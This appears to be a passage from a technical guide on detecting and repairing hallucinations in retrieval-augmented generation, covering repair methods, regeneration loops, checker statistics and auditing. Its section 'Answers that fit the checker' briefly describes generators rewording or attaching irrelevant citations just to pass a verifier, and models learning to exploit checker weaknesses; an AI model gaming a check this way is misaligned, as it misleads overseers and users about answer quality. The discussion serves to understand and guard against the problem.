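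The most direct comparison of repairs comes from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 Leiden University study. Its system flags faulty answers from RAGTruth, checks each claim in them and repairs the claims that fail.

For the first step, they trained Llama 2 detectors of two sizes five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. One run at each size produced no usable output. In the other runs, the 13-billion-parameter detector averaged an F1 of 78.8% and the 7-billion-parameter one 74.8%, but the scores varied too much between runs to show that the larger model was better.

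The repair experiment used the best of these runs, so a typical run would probably have done somewhat worse at this step. These are its results on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators marked a hallucination | 740 | 203 |
| Annotators marked none | 176 | 1,581 |

Precision was 81% and recall 78%. The 203 misses skipped the repair stage altogether.

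The second step split the 916 flagged answers into 7,926 claims. A prompted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored each claim for support, and the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair. On the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, the claim checker had a recall of 0.858 but a precision of only 0.401, so annotators had accepted about three in five of the claims it flagged.

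The checker ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88. But only 17% of the matched claims were unsupported, so its false alarms outnumbered its correct flags. A different pass mark wouldn't have solved this. Flagging only claims that scored below 0.1 raised precision to 0.464, so most flags were still false alarms, and it lowered recall to 0.789.

The researchers then repaired every flagged answer in three ways:

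- Deletion drops each flagged claim.
- Replacement substitutes the piece of source text that shares the most words with the claim. If that text fails a check, the system deletes the claim.
- Rewriting has a smaller Qwen model reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the system tries replacement and then deletion.

The check rejects text with a number, date or name that isn't in the source, and runs the claim checker again on the rest.

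One answer correctly repeated a news article's report that a woman could go to prison for 15 years, but added that police had arrested her on 26 March, which wasn't in the article. Deleting the claim also removed the correct prison term. Replacement used the article's own sentence about the prison term, and rewriting kept the term and dropped the date. Replacement did badly on a restaurant description, where it swapped an unsupported claim about the atmosphere for a complaint about the menu.

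Three language models then judged the repaired answers. The last three rows give the fall, in percentage points, in the share of answers that each one judged to contain a hallucination:

| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 64.3% | About 75% | 80.1% |
| Fall according to Qwen | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Fall according to Llama | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
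| Fall according to Gemma | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, and the repairs that kept more text removed fewer hallucinations. But their estimates of the size of the effect varied widely. For deletion, Qwen's estimate is nine times Gemma's, because Gemma rated nearly every answer faulty both before and after repair. Qwen was also the model that checked the claims, which may be why it found the largest improvements.

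The difference between replacement and rewriting is small, partly because the rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims. It rewrote 913 and replaced the other 459.

The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that annotators had marked as clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of these edited answers. Some of the removed claims may have been real errors, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many, but the claim checker's low precision suggests that many were fine.

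Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still complete, readable or useful, and a system can improve its hallucination score just by deleting more. A sensible rule is to delete a claim only if the question can be answered without it. The shop's system can delete the promise about payment, but it should correct the 60 days, because an answer to "How long do I have?" needs a deadline.

### RARR and Chain-of-Verification

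Two earlier methods established the idea of checking a draft and then revising it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, started with text that a model had written without any documents, and looked for evidence afterwards:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the facts in the text.
2. A web search finds a short passage for each question.
3. The model works out how the passage and the text would each answer the question.
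4. If the two answers differ, the model edits the text to agree with the passage and changes as little else as possible.

The third step prevents needless edits. When the researchers removed it, the system used a general passage about invasive species to change a statement about how one starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef, even though the passage didn't mention that starfish.

RARR's developers measured attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. An editor could score 100% on this by replacing the whole answer with any retrieved document, so they also measured how much of the original survived:

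preservation = intent × max(1 − edits ÷ original length, 0)

Intent is 1 if human annotators decide that the revision completely preserves the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Edits are the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Changing "60" to "30" in the refund answer replaces one of its 67 characters, so preservation is 0.99 if intent is 1. A good repair can still get a low preservation score. Deleting the payment promise, which also has to be removed, brings the total to 32 edits and lowers the score to 0.52.

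On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4%, with a preservation score of 83.1%. EFEC, an older trained editor, raised attribution to 48.3%, but its preservation score was only 10.4% because it often cut a passage down to one sentence. RARR still left more than half of the sentences without full support, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand, they reached full attribution and a preservation score of 88%.

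Some of RARR's edits introduced errors. It changed a television series' original broadcaster from NBC to MeTV because the passage it had found was about reruns. It also corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. Similarly, if the refund answer continued "so you can still return your jacket on day 45", changing 60 to 30 would make the answer contradict itself. After any repair, the system should check the whole answer again. Newer papers, such as *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), still compare their systems with RARR.

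The second method uses no documents. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write questions about its own draft, answer them without seeing the draft, and revise the draft to fit the answers. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no ones, because the model tended to agree with whatever the question suggested. For the refund answer, "How long does a customer have to ask for a refund?" is therefore a better question than "Is the limit 60 days?"

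The method relies on models knowing some facts that they get wrong in a longer answer. When Llama 65B listed people in a given profession who were born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly.

On biographies, revision raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The number of supported facts therefore fell only slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while the number of unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. On the lists of names, revision removed a larger share of the correct content. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

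The biography score rose from 60.8% to 63.7% when the model could not see its draft while answering the questions. A separate step that compared each answer with the draft accounted for the rest of the improvement.

### Correcting medical answers one claim at a time

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a RAG system for cancer guidelines. GPT-4o writes an answer from retrieved passages and splits it into individual facts. For each fact, the system retrieves seven passages and GPT-4o decides whether the fact is true or false. It rewrites false facts and checks them again, up to three times, then adds the corrections to the full answer.

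A new search for each fact worked better than reusing the passages used for the original answer. The system also accepts the question as a source, so it doesn't flag a patient's age or test results just because the guidelines don't mention them.

Medical evaluators compared the answers before and after correction:

| Questions | Number | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False facts caught |
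|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used in development | 50 | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 46% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 52% |

The rest got neither better nor worse. Answers about real cases, taken from meetings where specialists decide on a patient's treatment, improved most. No single guideline passage answered these questions, so the first drafts probably had more room for improvement. Outside the development set, the system caught only about half of the false facts. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

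Correction can also worsen more answers than it improves if the model isn't suited to the task. On the development questions, Qwen 3 32B improved 18% of answers and worsened 16%. OpenBioLLM 70B, a model trained on medical text, improved 4% and worsened 10%.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined how this harm happens. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer if the checker found a contradiction. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four retrieval set-ups, producing 1,920 final answers, then reviewed all 606 claims that the first check had flagged.

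Only 284 of the flagged claims (47%) were real errors. The checker was wrong about 235, and the other 87 agreed with another source or with a different version of the guidelines.

Many of these were the same claim flagged repeatedly. Grouping the repeats left 59 distinct errors and 75 distinct correct claims that the checker had flagged by mistake. Rewriting cleanly corrected 38 of the 59 errors, but it also turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors. A rewriter told to fix a correct figure may well change it to a wrong one.

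The checker still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them (35%). These errors affected only 1.7% of the answers, but that figure excludes errors the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong. The true share of answers with errors is therefore probably much higher than 1.7%.

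Checking flagged claims with a second model before rewriting them would prevent some of the errors that correction introduces. When GPT-5.4 rechecked the flagged claims, it did not flag 20 of the 44 that were right before correction made them wrong. But it also failed to confirm 50 of the 284 genuine errors, so requiring both checkers to agree would leave more errors uncorrected.

### Do the checker's comments help?

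A model can revise an answer using only its own judgement, or using a verdict, detailed comments or new evidence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that revision helps to the extent that the second pass has information the first one lacked.

Models usually gain little from revising without outside help. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most improved little over five rounds of revising on their own judgement, but considerably with feedback. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models failed to correct their own reasoning or made unstable revisions. These results don't come from RAG systems, where a model can at least consult the documents again.

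Medical questions gave a more mixed result. Vladika and colleagues compared their evidence-based corrections with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. They used AMEGA, a benchmark that scores answers against a list of criteria drawn from medical guidelines. These are five of the eight models they tested:

| Model | First score | Gain with fact-checking | Gain with Self-Refine |
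|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

The difference between the methods was statistically significant for only three models. Fact-checking was better for MedGemma and the small Llama, and Self-Refine was better for GPT-4o. Self-Refine may have done better for GPT-4o because a general review can add missing points that meet more of the criteria, while a fact check only examines statements already in the answer. If so, a service needs both kinds of feedback to produce complete answers.

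More detailed feedback seems to help, though the effect may be small. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had Llama 2 7B revise 450 of its RAGTruth answers using feedback from RAGLens, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The model fixed 29 faulty answers when given only the verdict on each answer, and 36 when the feedback also marked the suspicious words and explained the problem. A second version of RAGLens counted the fixes, so some of these answers may have changed just enough to pass that type of detector. The counts also don't show how many answers the model would have fixed if simply asked to try again.

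The most useful comment probably includes the correct information. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studied related systems that store experts' corrections and use them for later questions. Corrections were much less effective if they left out the right answer or buried it in a long explanation. For the refund answer, "The policy gives 30 days, not 60, and has nothing on payment times" is therefore a better comment than "The answer contains unsupported claims."

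Training can also teach a model to use feedback well. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) took a small model that answers questions about aerial and satellite images and trained it to revise its answers using a detector's feedback. As training went on, the model repaired a growing share of hallucinations and rarely made an answer worse.

The same comments can guide a repair to one claim or a completely new answer. A new answer makes sense if most of the old one is wrong or based on a misreading of the question. Otherwise, replacing the whole answer risks losing correct statements for no benefit. Regenerating without comments gives the model no new information.

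### Searching for more evidence

Another search helps when the evidence is missing, but not when the generator has misread evidence it already has. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that a standard RAG system retrieves once, before it starts writing, and so can't recover from a poor first search. Newer systems let the model decide when to search again and what to search for.

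*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) tested better retrieval and better checking separately. Choosing passages more carefully raised the share of exactly correct answers from 25.8% to 34.5%, but raised attribution precision, a measure of how well the sources support the answer, only from 0.52 to 0.58. Using an entailment model to guide the generator as it wrote raised attribution precision to 0.82, with almost no change in what the system retrieved.

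So the shop's system should search again for the payment time but not for the deadline, which is already in the context. The wording of the search matters too. When Gao and colleagues checked a claim that California grows the most peaches, searching with the claim itself returned an article supporting it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article naming South Carolina.

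### Warning the reader or declining to answer

A warning keeps all the information and lets the reader decide whether to trust it. This suits a doctor or lawyer who can open the source, but most customers won't check a refund policy, and may ignore the warning or distrust the whole answer. The warning should therefore mark the doubtful words and link to the relevant passage. In the cancer system, GPT-4o's first choice of passage for a fact was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its first three choices 92% of the time.

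About half of the flags in the cardiology study were wrong, so disagreement between two checkers may be a better reason to warn the reader or ask an expert. In a small sample, Masimov and colleagues found that 3 of the 11 accepted claims their second checker disputed were wrong, compared with only 2 of the 89 it didn't dispute.

Declining to answer is the safest option, but a system can easily overuse it. In *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for a competition on answering questions about photographs, many of them taken with smart glasses. The competition gave one point for a correct answer, half a point for a useful answer with minor errors and nothing for "I don't know", and deducted one point for a wrong answer.

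One system writes one answer with retrieved information and another without, then checks whether the two agree. A verifier also breaks the question into parts and gives a confidence score. The system answers only if the two versions agree and the confidence score is at least 0.9, or 1.0 when it has retrieved nothing useful. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

| System | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
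|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 27.9% | 9.6% | 62.5% |
| With the agreement check only | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Full system | 14.4% | 82.7% | 2.9% |

The full system nearly eliminated wrong answers but also lost about half of the correct ones. The percentages are consistent with 15 correct and three wrong answers on a test of just 104 questions. It isn't clear which part made the system decline so often, because a version with neither check still declined 95.2% of the questions. The cause may be the final decision rule, which declines by default.

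This caution made sense under the competition's rules. When a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Basic RAG was right on only 31% of the questions it answered, so a system that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Declining to answer also makes accuracy figures easy to misread. The full system was right on 83% of the questions it answered but only 14% of all questions. Anyone comparing systems needs both figures, since a system could reach 100% accuracy on the questions it answered by answering a single easy one correctly.

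A service can answer the part of a question that its sources support and say what it couldn't find, rather than decline the whole question. For the refund question, the best reply would be: "You can get a refund within 30 days with a receipt, except on sale items. I couldn't find how long payment takes."

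## What does regenerating until the check passes achieve?

Regenerating an answer until it passes the check lets a system answer more questions, but it doesn't make the answers that pass more reliable. If the attempts are independent, the share of passing answers that contain an unsupported statement is the same after ten attempts as after one. If some questions are harder than others, that share rises with each attempt.

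The loop itself is short:

1. Retrieve the context for the question.
2. Have the generator write an answer.
3. Run the checker. If the answer passes, send it and stop.
4. If the answer fails and attempts remain, go back to step 2, with or without the checker's comments.
5. If no attempts remain, use a fallback, such as declining to answer or passing the question to an employee.

A regeneration loop that has a retry limit but no fallback can return an answer that failed the check. In Mistral AI's *Codestral with self-correction*, a tutorial on generating code, the loop ends when the code works or the attempts run out. It returns the latest code either way, and only an error field shows whether that code failed. A RAG service built this way would send the customer the last rejected answer when its attempts ran out, unless other software checked that field.

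### LangGraph's loop and the original Self-RAG

Developers can build this kind of loop with LangGraph by defining the steps and the conditions for moving between them. *Self-Reflective RAG with LangGraph* (Gola, 2024) describes a version in which a prompted model first grades each retrieved document for relevance. If none is relevant, the system rewords the question and searches again. Otherwise, it writes one answer from the relevant documents, then checks whether the documents support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question.

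The two checks lead to different repairs. A chatbot built on this design and published on Ready Tensor sends an unsupported answer straight back to the generator, but runs a web search when an answer doesn't address the question. In Gola's example, an answer about types of agent memory passed the support check but wasn't fully useful. The system reworded the question and retrieved again, and the next answer passed both checks.

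Gola based this loop on Self-RAG, but the original method works differently. It trains the generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, to write its own verdicts, according to LangChain's *Self-RAG*. The generator writes these verdicts as special tokens among its ordinary text. The tokens record whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the new text fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is on a scale of 1 to 5. According to a guide from IBM, a separate critic model supplied the verdicts in the training data, and the generator learned to imitate them.

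Self-RAG also writes and grades a separate continuation for each retrieved passage. Gola's version uses prompts instead of the trained tokens, so it works with any capable model. It writes a single answer from all the relevant passages, which takes fewer calls.

IBM's guide builds a LangGraph loop in which one Granite model both generates and checks answers, at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0.1 it nearly always picks the most likely one. If the prompt doesn't change, a second attempt will often be almost the same as the first.

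### The result for independent attempts

The simplest case to analyse is the opposite one, in which every attempt is a fresh draw. Let *g* be the chance that an answer is sound, meaning that it contains no unsupported statements. Let *r* be the checker's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. Each attempt then has these chances:

- a = g(1 − f), that the answer is sound and passes
- b = (1 − g)(1 − r), that the answer is bad and passes
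- s = a + b, that the answer passes

The loop reaches attempt *k* only if the first *k* − 1 attempts all failed, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. The chance of delivering a sound answer on attempt *k* is therefore (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × a, and the chance of delivering a bad one is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × b. The first factor is the same in both, so sound and bad answers get through in the ratio a to b on every attempt. Adding up all attempts from 1 to *N* gives:

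chance of delivering an answer = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

share of delivered answers that are sound = a ÷ s

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the second formula. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the same result as part of a method for dividing a computing budget between writing answers and checking them.

The detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* provides realistic numbers. Of 2,700 answers, it passed 1,581 sound ones and 203 bad ones, so a is 0.586, b is 0.075 and s is 0.661. If a loop used this detector and every attempt were independent, 100 questions would end like this on average:

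| | No check | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 65.1 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Bad answer | 34.9 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Fallback | 0 | 33.9 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Bad share of delivered answers | 34.9% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The check alone cuts the share of bad answers from 34.9% to 11.4%. The first retry raises the share of questions that get an answer from 66% to 88%, and the second raises it to 96%. Per 100 questions, going from one attempt to three delivers about 27 more sound answers and three more bad ones. That is worthwhile for many services, but a team that monitors only the pass rate might mistake the 96% for accuracy.

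### Using the retries to be stricter

Retries can improve reliability indirectly by making a stricter pass mark practical. Suppose a stricter mark raises recall to 90% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. If the generator is right 65% of the time, only 49% of first attempts pass, which is too few for a good service without retries. With up to three attempts, 87% of questions get an answer, and 7.1% of those answers are bad, compared with 11.4% under the looser mark.

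Iyengar found this pattern with an AI agent that fixes software faults. When the agent had one attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 on a model's check lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some discarded patches were good and the agent could not try again. The best policy was to use no check with one attempt, a lenient pass mark with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

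Adding a second check can help more if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for a loop that accepts an answer only when it passes several checks. Each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is bad by (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f), or about 0.24 for the detector above. A second independent check of the same quality would cut the bad share from 11.4% to 3.0%, while the average number of attempts (1 ÷ s) would rise only from 1.5 to 1.8.

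In practice the gain would be smaller, because two checkers often miss the same errors.

### Uneven difficulty makes the loop worse

The calculation so far treats every question as equally hard. Suppose instead that the generator is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest, so the average is still 65%. If the check has a recall of 0.785 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, 1.2% of the passed answers to easy questions are bad, compared with 30.7% for hard ones.

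Easy questions mostly pass on the first attempt and leave the loop, so the later attempts go mainly to hard questions:

| Attempt | Bad share of answers that pass on this attempt | Sound answers for each bad one | Bad share of all answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.4% | 7.8 | 11.4% |
| Second | 21.3% | 3.7 | 13.5% |
| Third | 27.7% | 2.6 | 14.7% |
| No limit | Approaches 30.7% | Approaches 2.3 | 16.0% |

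Even though the checker is equally accurate on every attempt, an answer that passes on the third attempt is more than twice as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first, because questions that need three attempts tend to be hard.

Real differences in difficulty can be much larger than this. In the data that Iyengar used, Llama 3 8B solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Zhao and colleagues also found uneven error rates in GPT-6 Astra, which varied so sharply from step to step in chains of arithmetic that a single average didn't describe the results.

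Regenerating works worst when the generator repeats the same answer and the checker's verdict varies at random. A prompted judge's verdict can vary this way if it writes new reasoning for each check. A bad answer then has a 21.5% chance of passing one check but a 52% chance of passing at least one of three. With no limit on retries, every bad answer eventually passes, so the check achieves nothing. A simple precaution is to store each verdict and never check the same answer twice.

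### Evidence from code

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests to see which were actually correct. They generated at least 200 programs per task for one benchmark and 50 for the other.

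Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. This limits what retrying can achieve with a weak model. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's passing programs, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured how many attempts were worth making. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost between zero and eight points depending on the setting, and the score was zero if nothing passed. With realistic penalties for wrong programs, the best limit on attempts was often below ten and sometimes five or less, even with no penalty for computation. For weak models and large penalties, the best number was zero. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder and produced more wrong programs that passed, as in the example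 with easy and hard questions.

The wrong programs that passed were also worse in ways the tests didn't measure. For example, they followed the requested naming rules less often and had poorer comments and formatting. A RAG answer that wrongly passes a support check may likewise have other faults.

Across 17 models in Iyengar's analysis of similar data, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs, but they were harder to detect. In the formulas, *r* falls as *g* rises, so a team that upgrades its generator can't assume that its checker's recall will stay the same. For checkers that return a score, choosing a new pass mark for each generator removed this effect.

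### When more judges make it worse

Another way to spend computing time is to ask several judges about each answer and take a majority vote. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this backfires. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one judge accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of *k* judges accepts. With enough attempts, using *k* judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if:

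Fₖ ÷ F₁ > Tₖ ÷ T₁

The vote does harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and that a judge accepts each of these 75% of the time but each of the others only 5% of the time. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts nearly all of the convincing ones and almost none of the others, or about 60% in total.

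If 40% of all answers are right, and the single judge and the panel each accept 90% of those, then 56% of the answers the single judge accepts are right, compared with 50% for the panel. The panel does worse because voting amplifies whichever verdict most of the judges already tend to give.

Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On 500 maths problems, going from one judge to a vote of nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. The increase for wrong answers is proportionally larger, so the condition holds. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. But the effect was small, and the share of problems solved barely changed.

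On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, the share answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points.

Both studies mainly cover code, mathematics and science questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. The formulas also apply to RAG, because they depend only on the probability of each outcome. The measured numbers may not apply, since a RAG answer can be partly supported.

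### Loops in RAG systems

Few studies have measured such loops in RAG, and most of those change the retrieved documents between attempts. Each new attempt therefore has different input, which can raise *g*.

One of the more detailed tests comes from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility near Chicago. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, built an assistant that answers staff questions from logbooks, maintenance requests and other records. It gives each draft a score:

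score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.3 × grounding + 0.3 × completeness − 0.05 × unverified names

If the score is below 0.4, the system rewords the question, searches differently and tries again, up to twice. It then returns the best draft it has, with a minimum confidence value. Because the score is a sum of parts, a draft with no grounding at all could still score 0.7 if its sources were relevant and it seemed complete. Separate rules can trigger another round in some of these cases, such as when three or more names can't be verified.

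On 50 questions, adding the loop to the same search method lowered the share of unsupported claims from 9.4% to 7.9%, but this difference is too small to be reliable with so few questions. Most of the improvement came in the first corrective round, and later rounds gave no consistent benefit. On a harder subset of 19 questions, removing the loop lowered the share of unsupported claims from 7.7% to 7.1%, but the answers covered fewer essential facts. The assistant also has a lighter check that can request one rewrite before the loop starts. Without that check, the share of unsupported claims on the same 19 questions was 11.4%.

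*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026), a large comparison of RAG designs, also reports mixed results. Limiting a system to one, two, three or five rounds gave faithfulness scores of 0.853, 0.879, 0.868 and 0.891. The score was highest, at 0.905, with the checks for hallucinations and answer quality switched off. One possible reason is that a failed check made the system refine its evidence, which sometimes removed passages it needed. In one case it discarded 14 of 15 passages. The test set was small, and changing the judge moved scores by about 0.08, so none of these differences is reliable.

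Loops that mainly collect missing evidence do better for a few rounds. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), going from one round to three raised F1 from 0.398 to 0.447 on questions that need facts from several documents. In *FARSIQA* (2025), which applies the method to questions about Islam, the answers' average rank improved from 3.32 to 2.10 over three rounds. A fourth round improved it only to 2.08 and made the system slower and more expensive.

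*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) is more relevant to a checker that makes mistakes. It compares several methods of repeatedly checking and correcting answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly on maths and reasoning problems. When the checks were unreliable, further rounds often brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse. Both models are old, and none of the tasks involved retrieved documents.

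### Answers that fit the checker

Every bad answer that leaves the loop got past the checker, so the errors that reach customers are disproportionately the kinds it is worst at catching. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 answers are bad, 100 with a wrong number and 250 with an invented addition. The checker catches 40 of the wrong numbers and 235 of the additions, a respectable overall recall of 79%. Wrong numbers make up 29% of the bad answers that the generator writes but 80% of the bad answers that pass. Customers would mostly see errors like "60 days" in place of "30 days", and the same checker would probably miss them again if it were rerun.

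This happens even if each attempt is a blind retry. If the generator also receives the checker's comments, it can use them to correct the answer, such as by changing 60 days to 30. But it can also change the wording just enough to pass. If the checker flags "paid within five working days", the next draft might replace it with "paid promptly". The policy doesn't support that either, but the vaguer claim is easier to miss.

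These effects can cancel out. Suppose comments raise the share of sound answers on the second attempt from 65% to 80%, but recall falls from 78.5% to 50% because the remaining errors are better disguised. By the formulas, 12.2% of the answers that pass on that attempt are bad, slightly worse than the 11.4% on the first attempt, even though the generator produces more sound answers.

There is little direct evidence on how often answers adapt to a check in this way. In one form, which Mishra and colleagues list as a known failure of RAG systems that verify their own drafts, the system attaches an irrelevant source to a claim because the format requires a citation. For example, a refund answer could cite the 30-day line for its payment promise and pass a checker that only confirmed that each claim had a citation. Stroebl and colleagues raise a related concern that a model trained with an imperfect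 checker may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

A check for support alone also favours short answers. Levy and colleagues found that faithfulness scores fell by about 0.13 for every extra 100 tokens in an answer. Concise answers scored higher than long ones, but the order reversed once the researchers corrected for length. In a regeneration loop, "You can get a refund" passes on the first attempt, while a fuller answer with the deadline, the receipt requirement and the exclusion may fail, so that the customer gets a shorter one instead.

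The loop therefore needs to check for omissions as well, using the same list of essential points on every attempt.

### When to stop

Each attempt requires writing one answer and checking it. With the detector above, a loop with no limit averages 1.5 attempts per question, and a limit of three lowers this only slightly. If writing takes five seconds and checking takes seven, then under that limit 66% of customers wait 12 seconds, 22% wait 24 and 12% wait 36. Customers also can't start reading early, because the answer being written may not be the one sent. Levy and colleagues' two systems with up to three rounds of verification took 12 and 14 seconds on average, compared with five for a simpler one.

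The risk of errors is usually a better reason than computing costs to keep the limit on attempts low. Suppose a bad answer does *C* times as much harm as a sound one does good, and the fallback has zero value. Another attempt is worthwhile only if such attempts would deliver more than *C* sound answers for each bad one.

In the example with easy and hard questions, the first attempt delivers 7.8 sound answers for each bad one, the second 3.7 and the third 2.6. The service should stop after one attempt if a bad answer does five times as much harm as a sound one does good, and after two if it does three times as much.

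The online shop from the earlier cost example would have to be even stricter. A sound answer that goes out without review saves the shop $2, and a bad one costs it an extra $18, so *C* is 9. With a generator this unreliable, an employee should review even the answers that pass on the first attempt. On the easy questions, the loop delivers about 80 sound answers for each bad one, so the shop could send those answers without review.

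Failures can help the service decide what to do next. If the checker flags the same claim twice, the evidence is probably missing or the generator keeps misreading it, so a different search or a direct correction makes more sense than a third draft. If two drafts are nearly identical, further attempts will probably add nothing. Once an answer has passed, generating more answers and choosing at random among those that pass gains nothing, as Iyengar's formula shows. In the coding tests, stopping at the first passing answer saved 5% to 25% of the computing budget.

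Some systems instead write several answers and send the one with the highest score. The success of this approach depends heavily on how well the checker ranks the best candidates. In Iyengar's data, using it with one scoring method solved 86% to 93% of the maths problems, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions, it solved about 43%, less than a single judge call did.

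### Auditing the answers that pass

The loop's records can't show how many bad answers got through, because the checker accepted all of them. To estimate that number, the service has to have people, or a different checker, examine a random sample of passed answers. If reviewers found 23 bad answers in a sample of 200, the true share would probably be between 8% and 17%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in a loop with a 96% pass rate.

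The sample should include extra answers that passed on the second or third attempt, since these are likely to be the worst. Recording the attempt number with each answer makes them easy to find and shows whether the limit on attempts is too high. If the share of bad answers rises steeply between the first and second attempts, the service should allow fewer attempts. The overall rate has to weight each group by its real size, or the extra late answers will make the loop look worse than it is.

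A checker used for auditing should not also be used in the regeneration loop. Once answers have to pass the checker, the remaining errors will be the ones it misses, and its results will no longer be independent. Sainju and colleagues separated these roles in their evaluation. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and Claude models judged them. A Gemini model then rescored the full system's answers, and its scores largely matched the Claude models' judgments.

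Another model can still miss the same errors as the first checker, as the maths judges did, so people should label at least part of the sample. Reviewers should also see the question and the full context so they can spot omissions.
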